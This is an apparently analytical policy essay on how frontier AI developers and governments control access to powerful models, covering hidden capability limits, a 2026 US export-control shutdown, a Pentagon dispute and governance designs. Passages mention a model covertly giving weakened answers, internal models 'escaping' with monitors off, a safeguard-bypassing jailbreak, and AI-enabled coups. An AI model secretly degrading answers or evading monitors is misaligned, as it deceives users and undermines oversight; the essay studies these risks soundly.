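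In the revised system card, Anthropic says it worried about speeding up other developers whose models would pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and few companies would willingly help a competitor. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, as calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limit but made it visible.

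A user who runs into an announced limit can try another company's model, but one who runs into a hidden limit gets a bad answer and may believe it. A researcher might drop a good idea because she tested the weakened version the model gave her. She also can't distinguish a deliberately poor answer from an ordinary mistake, so she has reason to doubt every answer on the subject, even if Anthropic weakens very few. Competition doesn't discourage hidden limits either, because customers won't leave over something they don't notice. If a company later extended its hidden limits from rival developers to journalists investigating it, outsiders might never find out.

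Hiding a limit can make it harder to evade, because an attacker who sees a block knows to try another wording. Secrecy would have helped against the laboratory that tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. But Anthropic announced its limits on hacking and biology, where determined attackers pose a greater danger, and hid the one that affected competing developers.

The episode also fits badly with Anthropic's own account of risk. Its system card lists "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers" as one way a model with bad goals could do harm. Under the original policy, Fable would have done a mild version of this on the company's instructions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. A company can sincerely fear reckless rivals and also profit from slowing them down, so the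 policy doesn't prove that Anthropic was using safety as an excuse. Users would have had no way to tell which motive was behind a weakened answer.

### Bargaining with governments

A developer that controls access also has something governments want. Krishnan reports that Anthropic briefed two US agencies before it announced Mythos Preview, while governments outside Project Glasswing had to wait for access. A country that wants to check its networks with the best tool therefore needs an American company to grant it access, and the company could ask for something in return, such as lighter regulation. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done this.

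In the best-documented case, a government order made a developer shut off its own models. According to the Stimson Center, Amazon told White House officials on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. That warning prompted an order against foreign users, and Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it couldn't sort its customers by nationality. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the order was also a response to unauthorised people getting into restricted models. The Stimson Center notes that the order followed a public dispute over military use of Claude and suggests officials may also have wanted to discipline the company.

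Whatever the motive, the order showed that a developer's bargaining power depends on which government it faces. Anthropic could make a small foreign country wait, but it couldn't hold out against Washington for even a few days. Foreign customers learned that they depended on both Anthropic and the US government. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects states to take much firmer control of frontier AI, as they did with tanks and missiles.

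### Behind closed doors

A developer's own staff use a model before any customer does. Anthropic reports "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before its release and says it ran most of the tests itself. METR and other outsiders also tested the model, but testing a model is different from checking what employees do with it.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that a developer's researchers commonly run their tests on "helpful-only" models, which lack the guardrails of the versions released to customers. A malicious employee could use such a model to plan a large cyberattack or pass its weights to a foreign government. The harm can also reach people who have no dealings with the company, as happened with Hugging Face in July. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared that incident to an aeroplane that crashes on a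 test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

Toh (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that companies have often failed to put internal safeguards in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

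A developer's staff are less likely to attempt misuse than thousands of anonymous customers, because they are few, known by name and have a lot to lose. But an employee who does try has a more capable model, fewer filters to get past and colleagues who trust her. *Vetted access* programmes don't address this risk, because they only check people outside the company.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a developer with sufficiently advanced internal models might acquire abilities that people associate with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and cyberweapons. A company has no internal equivalent of the courts, elections and parliament that restrain a democratic state's use of such abilities.

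### Doing without people who could refuse

The most serious version of this worry is that a few people could use AI to seize control of a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this might work in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People trying to take power illegally have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse, stall or warn somebody. If AI systems can do the helpers' work, the plotters need fewer people and face fewer refusals.

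Suppose a plot needs 500 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 10 people, that chance rises to about 90%. These figures are invented, and real people influence one another, but the example shows how much protection comes from a plot needing many people.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would make such a plot easier: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, loyalties hidden inside AI systems, and exclusive access to the most useful AI abilities, such as planning, weapons design and hacking. Access limits are most relevant to the third. If everyone had equally good AI, the plotters' opponents could use it to detect and resist them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use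 of their company's next model and gradually start using it for their own goals.

Hacking skill could help such a group, even one with few armed supporters, disrupt communications or government systems at a decisive moment. Limiting access to Mythos keeps the tool away from would-be plotters outside the company and lets the early partners repair systems that plotters would attack. But it also leaves one private company to decide which systems count as vital and which people to trust. A group planning to seize power would have a strong reason to infiltrate or pressure that company.

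This remains a warning about future systems, since no one is known to have attempted it. Breaking into computers doesn't make soldiers obey or give anyone control of the streets. A plot that relied on hacking autonomous weapons would have to wait until armies used them widely. The argument also depends on AI that is good enough to replace capable people. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it is a danger now is much weaker than the evidence for developers' everyday power over customers and rivals.

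### What holds a developer back

Rival companies are the most immediate check on a developer's power. If Anthropic won't help an individual maintainer with an exploit, the maintainer can apply to OpenAI instead. A developer that treats honest customers too harshly loses some of them if a rival has a comparable model and different rules.

Public criticism made Anthropic change the hidden limits within a day. It worked because Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a paragraph of its system card, even though users couldn't see when it applied to them. Without that paragraph, there might have been no outcry.

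Employees can restrain a developer by refusing to carry out a decision, telling outsiders or leaving. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, publicly criticised the Fable limits after leaving the company. According to Goldman, he argued that concentrating such capabilities slows science. But this restraint weakens as AI takes over more of the employees' work. Transformer reports that Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June. Engineers still decide what to build and check the results, but losing one who objects may delay a project less than it once did.

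Courts can enforce contracts, stop illegal monopolies and punish crimes, but they are slow and need someone to bring a case. A customer can't sue over a weakened answer she never noticed. Governments can act much faster, as the June order showed, but an order strong enough to restrain a company can also cut off hospitals and software maintainers.

### Short leads, one after another

A developer's power over access depends on how long it stays ahead. Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its index of general capability between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed there for about seven weeks. Few customers would become permanently dependent on one company in that time. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball describes the model that caused so much alarm in April as about on trend for its size and the computing power used to train it. If so, other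 companies with similar resources could expect to build something comparable.

The index may miss some leads because it can't rank secret models, and because a company can be ahead in one dangerous skill while trailing in general ability. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, only Mythos Preview wrote complete exploits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so later in the year, though probably with some help from memory. Anthropic's lead in writing exploits thus seems to have lasted months, which is longer than seven weeks but still temporary.

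The Stimson Center argues that access limits are already concentrating power in a few companies and US agencies. It also expects an openly available equivalent of Mythos within a year. Both claims can be true if Anthropic and OpenAI have better models to withhold by the time an open model matches Mythos Preview, and the same happens with each later model. Otherwise, the power gained from withholding a model should disappear once anyone can download an equal one.

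The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. But it worries about the precedent for companies with worse intentions, and that restrictions divert money and attention from repairing systems. The worry about precedent is well founded, since the hidden limits came from a company that the Stimson Center itself credits with taking ethics seriously. The worry about repairs is harder to support, because although maintainers do need more help, there is little evidence that they would have got it if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. Stronger defences are also a poor substitute for access limits in biology, where a vaccine may take years.

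A seven-week lead is too short for a company to take over an industry, but a few hours could be enough to steal data or sabotage a network. Frequent changes in which company leads therefore protect customers from lasting dependence much better than they protect the public from a single reckless or criminal act.

### Could AI research make a lead last?

A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one. Jeremy Howard, who heads the AI research group Fast.ai, said of the Fable limits that Anthropic could use its top model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. He therefore expected the imbalance of power to grow.

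A simple calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose the leader has a two-month lead over a rival and a new model that doubles the speed of its research. The table shows the position six months later, with progress measured in months of work at the old speed.

| What the rival can do | Leader's advantage in progress | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current position |
|---|---|---|
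| Rent the leader's model from the first day | 2 months | 1 month |
| Build an equally useful model two months later | 4 months | 2 months |
| Never get the same speed-up | 8 months | 8 months |

In the second row, the leader's advantage in progress doubles, but the rival is still only two months behind because it also works twice as fast. Faster research widens the gap between two models without necessarily making the lead last longer. The lead lasts much longer only if something, such as a lack of computing power, stops the rival from getting the same speed-up. A rule against using the leader's model for AI research moves the rival from the first row to the second, which doubles the time it needs.

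It is unclear whether any of this was happening in 2026. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and that METR's outside tests were consistent with its overall conclusion. But Anthropic measured the pace itself, and the card dates from June, before several newer models. Transformer reports that OpenAI had increased the share of computing power used for writing its internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. This shows that OpenAI relied heavily on its models, but slow experiments could still have limited how fast its research moved.

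Howard proposed that the company with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier research but let everyone else do so. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he said the frontier then wouldn't advance "by definition". That doesn't follow, because a rival could use the model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier and make the rival the new leader. His rule would spread power more evenly, but it could speed up the developers that Anthropic fears have weaker safeguards.

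A restriction that also applied to the leading developer would avoid some of this conflict. Anthropic says it held back the 5.2 models' gains in certain AI research skills. If its researchers use the same weights, the restriction slows them as well as their rivals. But outsiders can't check whether the company keeps a stronger version for itself.

### One dominant company or a few?

One company is dominant if nobody else offers a comparable model for long enough that customers and governments have to accept its terms. Dominance is shared if a few companies take turns in the lead and everyone else depends on at least one of them. The evidence up to late 2026 supports shared dominance. The lead changed often, OpenAI caught up with Anthropic on writing exploits, and both companies ran programmes that gave approved customers access with fewer safeguards.

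When several companies dominate the market together, customers have some choice, but not on matters where the companies behave alike. Anthropic and OpenAI both check identities and make it easier for established security professionals to get the strongest tools. They could arrive at similar rules without a secret agreement, since they face the same attackers and officials and can read each other's terms. If all the leading companies refuse someone, that person gains nothing when the lead passes from one of them to another.

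If several companies have powerful internal models, the effect on the risk of a coup is mixed. Several small groups could misuse one, but no group can count on being the only one with such a model, and others would have the means to resist a coup attempt.

If one company stayed at the top of Epoch's index for a year while its rivals fell further behind, the case that a single company could dominate would become much stronger. A company could also pull ahead by keeping its best model for its own research and selling only weaker ones. That would be harder to notice, because its published scores might be level with its rivals'.

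## Should governments decide, alone or with others?

Competition restrains a developer only when a rival offers different terms, and criticism does so only when somebody notices a problem. A government can order a company to stop selling a model, fine it if it disobeys, and impose the same rules on all its competitors. Within ten days in June 2026, the United States first invited developers to cooperate, then cut off every foreign national's access to one developer's newest models.

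### The order of 2 June

US officials were already seeing some models before release. On 5 May the Trump administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI, the government's testing centre, such access, EY reports. The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a more formal but still voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold. A developer could ask whether its model qualifies and let the government use it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Officials would also help choose those partners.

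The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive ones, uses a classified test to decide which models are covered. No developer has to take part, and the order says its section on frontier models doesn't authorise compulsory licences or permits. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

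The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come long before the public release. If Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview under this framework, agencies could have had it a month before Apple and Microsoft did.

The order also addresses the complaint that small utilities and hospitals could not get the best scanning tools. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for network defence, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches.

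The framework was due by 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A few days later, Leicht wrote that the administration had refused to publish it. Officials and developers can still follow an unpublished framework, but hospitals can't use it to find out whether they qualify for access.

### Eighteen days without Fable

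Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. That covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

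The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for something it may have been free to send before. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. An exported chip physically leaves the country, but a customer in Berlin who asks Fable a question never receives the model's weights. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of a model.

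Accounts differ on why the US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both accounts may be right, since the letter could have named that risk without giving evidence of it.

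| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign users, and Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

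The letter of 26 June replaced the nationality test with a list of trusted organisations. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the exemption covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. According to the letter, Anthropic had agreed in return to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter does not explain this phrase.

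Anthropic published four commitments of its own when the controls ended. It would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It also installed the new classifier that blocks the reported technique. Anthropic says this classifier flags innocent requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so part of the settlement's burden fell on ordinary programmers.

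### Quick to stop, slow to restore

The government took Fable off the market in an evening, which no court or rival could have done. If an attacker had been using it to shut down hospitals, that speed might have saved lives. But Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the question, says weaker models could do everything the reported technique exposed. The government published no evidence that would let outsiders check.

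Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it couldn't carry out the rule as written and shut out Americans as well. Even a perfect nationality check would have been a poor test of threat, because it would have admitted an American thief and excluded a British maintainer.

Anderljung and Hazell's proposed test shows how poorly a ban on foreigners targets misuse. In the earlier example of the anonymous customers, the value ratio was 0.4, so a restriction needed a targetedness above 2.5 to do more good than harm. If 60% of a model's honest users are foreign, a ban on foreigners would have a targetedness of only 1.67 (100% ÷ 60%) even if every thief were foreign too, so it would fail. The ban would pass if officials had good reason to expect much greater harm, such as a hostile army using the model against power grids. But they would need to show why that army couldn't use an American's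 account.

The order also took cyber tools away from some of the people it was meant to protect. Axios reports that the sudden loss of access "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its other partners at home and abroad.

Nobody outside the Commerce Department had an agreed role in reviewing the decision. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and who could restore access. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export control at the department, told a House committee that no other agencies had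 reviewed the move and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the Commerce Department, which had shut them off.

### A customer with an army

Governments also want to use these models, so they have a stake in the rules they set. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began over how the military could use Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the company had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it had agreed to drop every other restriction, but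 the department had insisted on "all lawful uses" since September 2025.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". The department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

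The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of them. That law concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and the judge held that this term did not describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The judge also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

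The law before the appeals court in Washington covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. On 25 September the court ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, and that the company's motive doesn't matter. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

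The Pentagon has a serious argument that an essential supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026) makes it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. A commander does need to know in advance what a system will refuse to do. That is a good reason to buy a different model, but a weaker one to treat the supplier like a saboteur, and Thayer accepts that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review.

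The September ruling affects only what the government and its contractors may use, so it didn't stop Anthropic from selling Claude to anyone else. But developers of all kinds train models to refuse harmful requests. If that training counts as "manipulation", a government can exclude a supplier because of its safeguards, which gives any company that wants military contracts a reason to weaken its own.

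The case also shows that an appeal may do little to help a company during a war. In an earlier order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict, and decided not to override the department lightly.

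### Promises, powers and bills

On 29 September the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely about measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Under the accord, nobody has to act if an auditor finds that a company gave access to the wrong people.

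Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change any fine the Commission imposes.

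These powers apply to American companies that sell in Europe, but they only let the Commission stop a sale. It can't make Anthropic serve a hospital in Lisbon, and it can't lift an American export control. Even if it had held these powers in June, it couldn't have restored any European defender's access.

The US Congress had passed no comparable law by early December. AP found no consensus on what a law should contain, although leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports. Some lawmakers also wanted companies to keep a "kill switch". Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can still veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore expects openings for legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

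The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 23 July, deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Act's threshold. Officials can easily check whether a model exceeds such a threshold, but developers keep finding ways to train with less computation, so a later model could fall below it and hack just as well as one above it.

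The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in these areas. Under changes announced on 19 November, stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised bill would also require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

Anthropic's own draft bill is more specific about who could stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to block one, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

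Under that bill, Lutnick couldn't have sent his June letter. He would have had to persuade a judge that a technique for finding a few software flaws threatened a disaster, and he would probably have failed if weaker models could do the same. This review would protect users from a hasty shutdown, but the threshold for disaster is high, and it suits the company that proposed it. A model that helped criminals commit a thousand separate break-ins that each caused $500,000 of damage might never meet the threshold, even though the total damage would be $500 million.

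### The case for state control

People who want the state in charge usually start by comparing frontier models to weapons. No democracy lets a private company decide who may have a missile, and a model that can break into a power company might do comparable damage. A government, unlike a company, can gather intelligence about hostile buyers, punish rule-breakers and answer to voters. On this view, Anthropic's choice of launch partners was a national defence decision that no elected official had made.

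The comparison to a missile fits a finished exploit for a power grid better than it fits a general model, because maintainers also use the model to fix their software. If the state controlled the whole model as a weapon, it would also control a large part of ordinary programming. It could instead restrict particular uses, such as writing exploits for industrial equipment, and leave the rest alone.

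Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, opposes both nationalisation, in which the state would own or run the leading developers, and licensing, in which a developer would need official permission before releasing a model. In his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that would examine and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with their models.

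The events of 2026 strengthen the case against nationalisation. The Pentagon wanted a model without Anthropic's two limits, and a government that owned Anthropic could have removed them. It would then have controlled the most capable models as well as the army and police. Licensing leaves the companies in private hands, but officials who can refuse licences have many chances to punish a company they dislike. The June letter required licences for the models of one company, which was already in court with another department of the same government, though the timing doesn't prove a political motive.

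Private verification has its own weakness, because the companies would choose and pay the people who check them. They might favour lenient verifiers, much as banks before 2008 could shop around for a favourable credit rating. The government could withdraw a verifier's authorisation, but only after noticing the leniency. Protecting developers from lawsuits would also remove one of the few ways a hospital could get compensation from a careless developer. The arrangement would work better if someone other than the developer assigned the verifier, and if a developer lost its protection whenever it concealed evidence.

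Leicht expects the state to take control of frontier AI, so he thinks the argument over whether it should hardly matters. He argues that each concession to security officials raises another question, such as why developers should sell a public model openly if it can leak its methods to distillers, or why companies should be allowed to run it in poorly guarded data centres. Developers can only answer that such leaks are unlikely or would take time, and he doubts that this will satisfy an intelligence official. He also thinks control could last, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, scarce chips and investors whom a government can influence.

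His forecast fits the events of June fairly well. The controls ended after 18 days, but Anthropic's commitments to the government remained, which matches his claim that such moves often get half-reversed and "something usually sticks". But the White House denied wanting oversight, and its September accord was voluntary. Washington's control over chips also doesn't let it withdraw Chinese open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

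Leicht wants reformers to focus on how the state exercises control. He would divide power between intelligence services and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. The advice is useful even if his forecast is wrong, because the June letter showed how much a single department could do without anyone else's agreement.

### When the attacker also rations defence

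The executive order lets the NSA decide which models count as dangerous. Few organisations know more about breaking into networks. But the agency also collects software flaws to spy on foreign targets, as the leak behind WannaCry showed, and it loses a way into their systems whenever somebody fixes one.

Under the framework, the agency could get a new model up to 30 days before the companies that would use it to repair their software. It could find hundreds of flaws in that time. The order protects the developer's trade secrets but doesn't require the government to report the flaws it finds. An agency that wanted to leave a few of them unrepaired would also have a reason to prefer a short list of trusted partners. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done this with AI, and it also has a defensive mission. The conflict would exist even if everyone involved were honest, because a single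 official has to weigh an intelligence operation he can see against break-ins at hospitals he may never hear about.

The US government already has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency discovers an unknown software flaw, representatives of several departments meet to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for a while. The Commerce and Treasury departments take part alongside the CIA and the Pentagon, so business interests are represented. An agency that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the president's national security staff.

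A similar panel could review decisions about access to a model. Before cutting off hospitals and allies, Commerce would have had to hear from officials who work with them. But the existing process is mostly secret, the NSA runs its secretariat, and companies and hospitals can't appeal. A panel that copied this process unchanged would divide power only within the government.

### Six ways to divide control

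Other designs bring in people from outside the government, and they differ in what those people may see and stop.

| Design | Who knows | Who decides | Who can veto | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published access criteria | Developer and applicant | Developer, under the published rules | An outside reviewer | A refused applicant |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer and evaluators | Developer | Nobody, unless a law lets evaluators halt a test | Evaluators, by going to a regulator |
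| Required audits | Developer, and later the auditor | Developer | A regulator, after a bad audit | Developer, against the findings |
| Public-private threshold body | Companies, officials, researchers and likely victims | The body, by vote | Government, for a limited time | Developers and affected users |
| Review by several agencies | The agencies | A panel of their officials | National security staff | Only the agencies, unless a law adds others |
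| Tiered open-weight release | Developer and outside testers | Developer, at each stage | A regulator, before anyone can download the weights | Developer |

The easiest improvement is to publish the criteria for access. The developer states what an applicant has to prove and gives written reasons for any refusal, which an outside reviewer can overturn. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish many of their conditions, so the main change would be adding the reviewer. This design helps maintainers who work alone, but it doesn't address misuse by the developer's own staff.

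Embedded evaluators can see that misuse because they work inside the company for months and watch its tests and internal use. An evaluator at OpenAI in July might have asked why the monitors were off. A law could give evaluators the right to stay, which the later investigators lacked. It could also have a regulator assign them, so that a company couldn't replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. But evaluators who work alongside the staff for a long time may start to see risks as the staff do.

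An auditor visits less often and checks records against rules. One could sample approved accounts and count how many belonged to the people who had applied for them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, and its policy director, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Anthropic's draft bill would require registered evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. That is quick for an auditor, but both the June shutdown and some attacks fit within a single day.

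Someone also has to decide what counts as dangerous. After the June episode, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the June technique would have scored low on at least the first criterion. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on a scale beforehand, officials could have tested the score Anthropic claimed, and Anthropic would have known what standard it had to meet.

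The companies drafting this scale would also be judged by it, and several of them sell access to the same models. A public-private body could take over the work, with votes for hospitals and independent security researchers. It would need a small secretariat able to run tests quickly, because a committee that meets four times a year can't keep up with models that change every few weeks.

For open-weight models, the veto has to come before release, since nobody can recall a download. A developer could first offer such a model from its own servers while outside testers fine-tune it to see what it can do without safeguards. Approved research groups could then get the weights, followed by the public once the model adds little to what people can already download. If switchable modules prove reliable, a developer could publish the core earlier and hold back a sensitive module. Giving weights to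 approved groups is risky. Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online within about a week. A country's tiers also don't bind developers elsewhere, which limits what one government can achieve alone.

Each additional veto causes more honest applicants to be refused. Suppose a developer and an agency each wrongly refuse 10% of honest applicants and wrongly approve 10% of dishonest ones. If both must agree and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dishonest applicants are approved, but 19% of honest ones are refused. An appeal that corrects half of the wrongful refusals reduces that to 9.5%. The agency also needs its own evidence, because if it only reads the developer's file, it will make the same mistakes and its check will add little safety.

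### A hospital abroad asks for access

The security team at a group that runs twelve hospitals in Portugal might want an American developer's model to write working exploits against the group's own patient-record system. The exploits would help the team decide which flaws justify taking the system offline for repairs.

In one design, a US agency decides alone through export licences. The developer applies for a licence on the group's behalf, and officials check whether the group has links to a hostile state. They may know that one of its suppliers is a front for foreign intelligence, which the developer could not discover, but they know much less about Portuguese hospitals. Ordinary US export rules give officials up to 90 days to decide or pass the application to the president. An appeal goes to the head of the bureau that refused the licence, and the export-control law exempts most such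 decisions from the usual court review.

In the other design, several parties share the work. A body with members from allied governments, developers, hospitals and security research publishes the criteria. Portugal's cybersecurity agency confirms that the group owns the network it wants to test. The developer checks the group's logins and devices and decides within five days. The US government then has ten days to object. If it does, it must show its evidence to a small appeals panel whose members are allowed to see secret material. An objection lapses after 30 days unless the panel upholds it.

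| | One US agency | Shared decision |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 90 days, or longer if the case goes to the president | 15 days if nobody objects, up to 45 if the panel has to rule |
| Expertise | Strong on foreign spies, weak on the hospitals | Each party judges what it knows |
| Accountability | To the president and Congress, with little recourse for the group | Written reasons and an outside panel |
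| Damage if someone captures the decider | Can reach every foreign applicant at once | Limited by the other parties, unless someone captures the body that writes the criteria |

A faster review can save the group money. Suppose the group faces a 2% chance each month of an attack that would cost it $20 million, and the model would halve that chance. Each month of waiting then costs $200,000 on average, so a 90-day review costs $600,000 and a 15-day review $100,000. Suppose also that the longer review halves the chance that a criminal gets hold of the group's access, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The longer review is then worth the extra $500,000 only if such a leak would cause more than $1 billion of harm. A stolen login that the developer can cut off would rarely do that much damage, but a leak of comparable help with biological weapons might, so the longer review makes more sense there.

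Capture would work differently in a single agency and in the shared system. If a minister's friends controlled the single agency, they could favour one country's hospitals or demand concessions from another's government, and use secrecy to hide it. In the shared system, a corrupt developer could approve a bad applicant only if Washington failed to object, and a corrupt official in Washington could delay a good applicant by about a month. The weak point is the body that writes the criteria. If large companies dominated it, they could set conditions that only large companies meet, and every later decision would look fair. Published votes and a regular outside review of who gets refused would make this easier to spot.

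The shared system is also harder to build. Allies would have to trust one another's checks, but Portugal's agency might vouch too readily for a Portuguese company. The United States would have to let outsiders overrule it about an American product, which it may refuse to do for its most sensitive cases. A weaker version would let the United States make the final decision but require it to give written reasons and meet a deadline.

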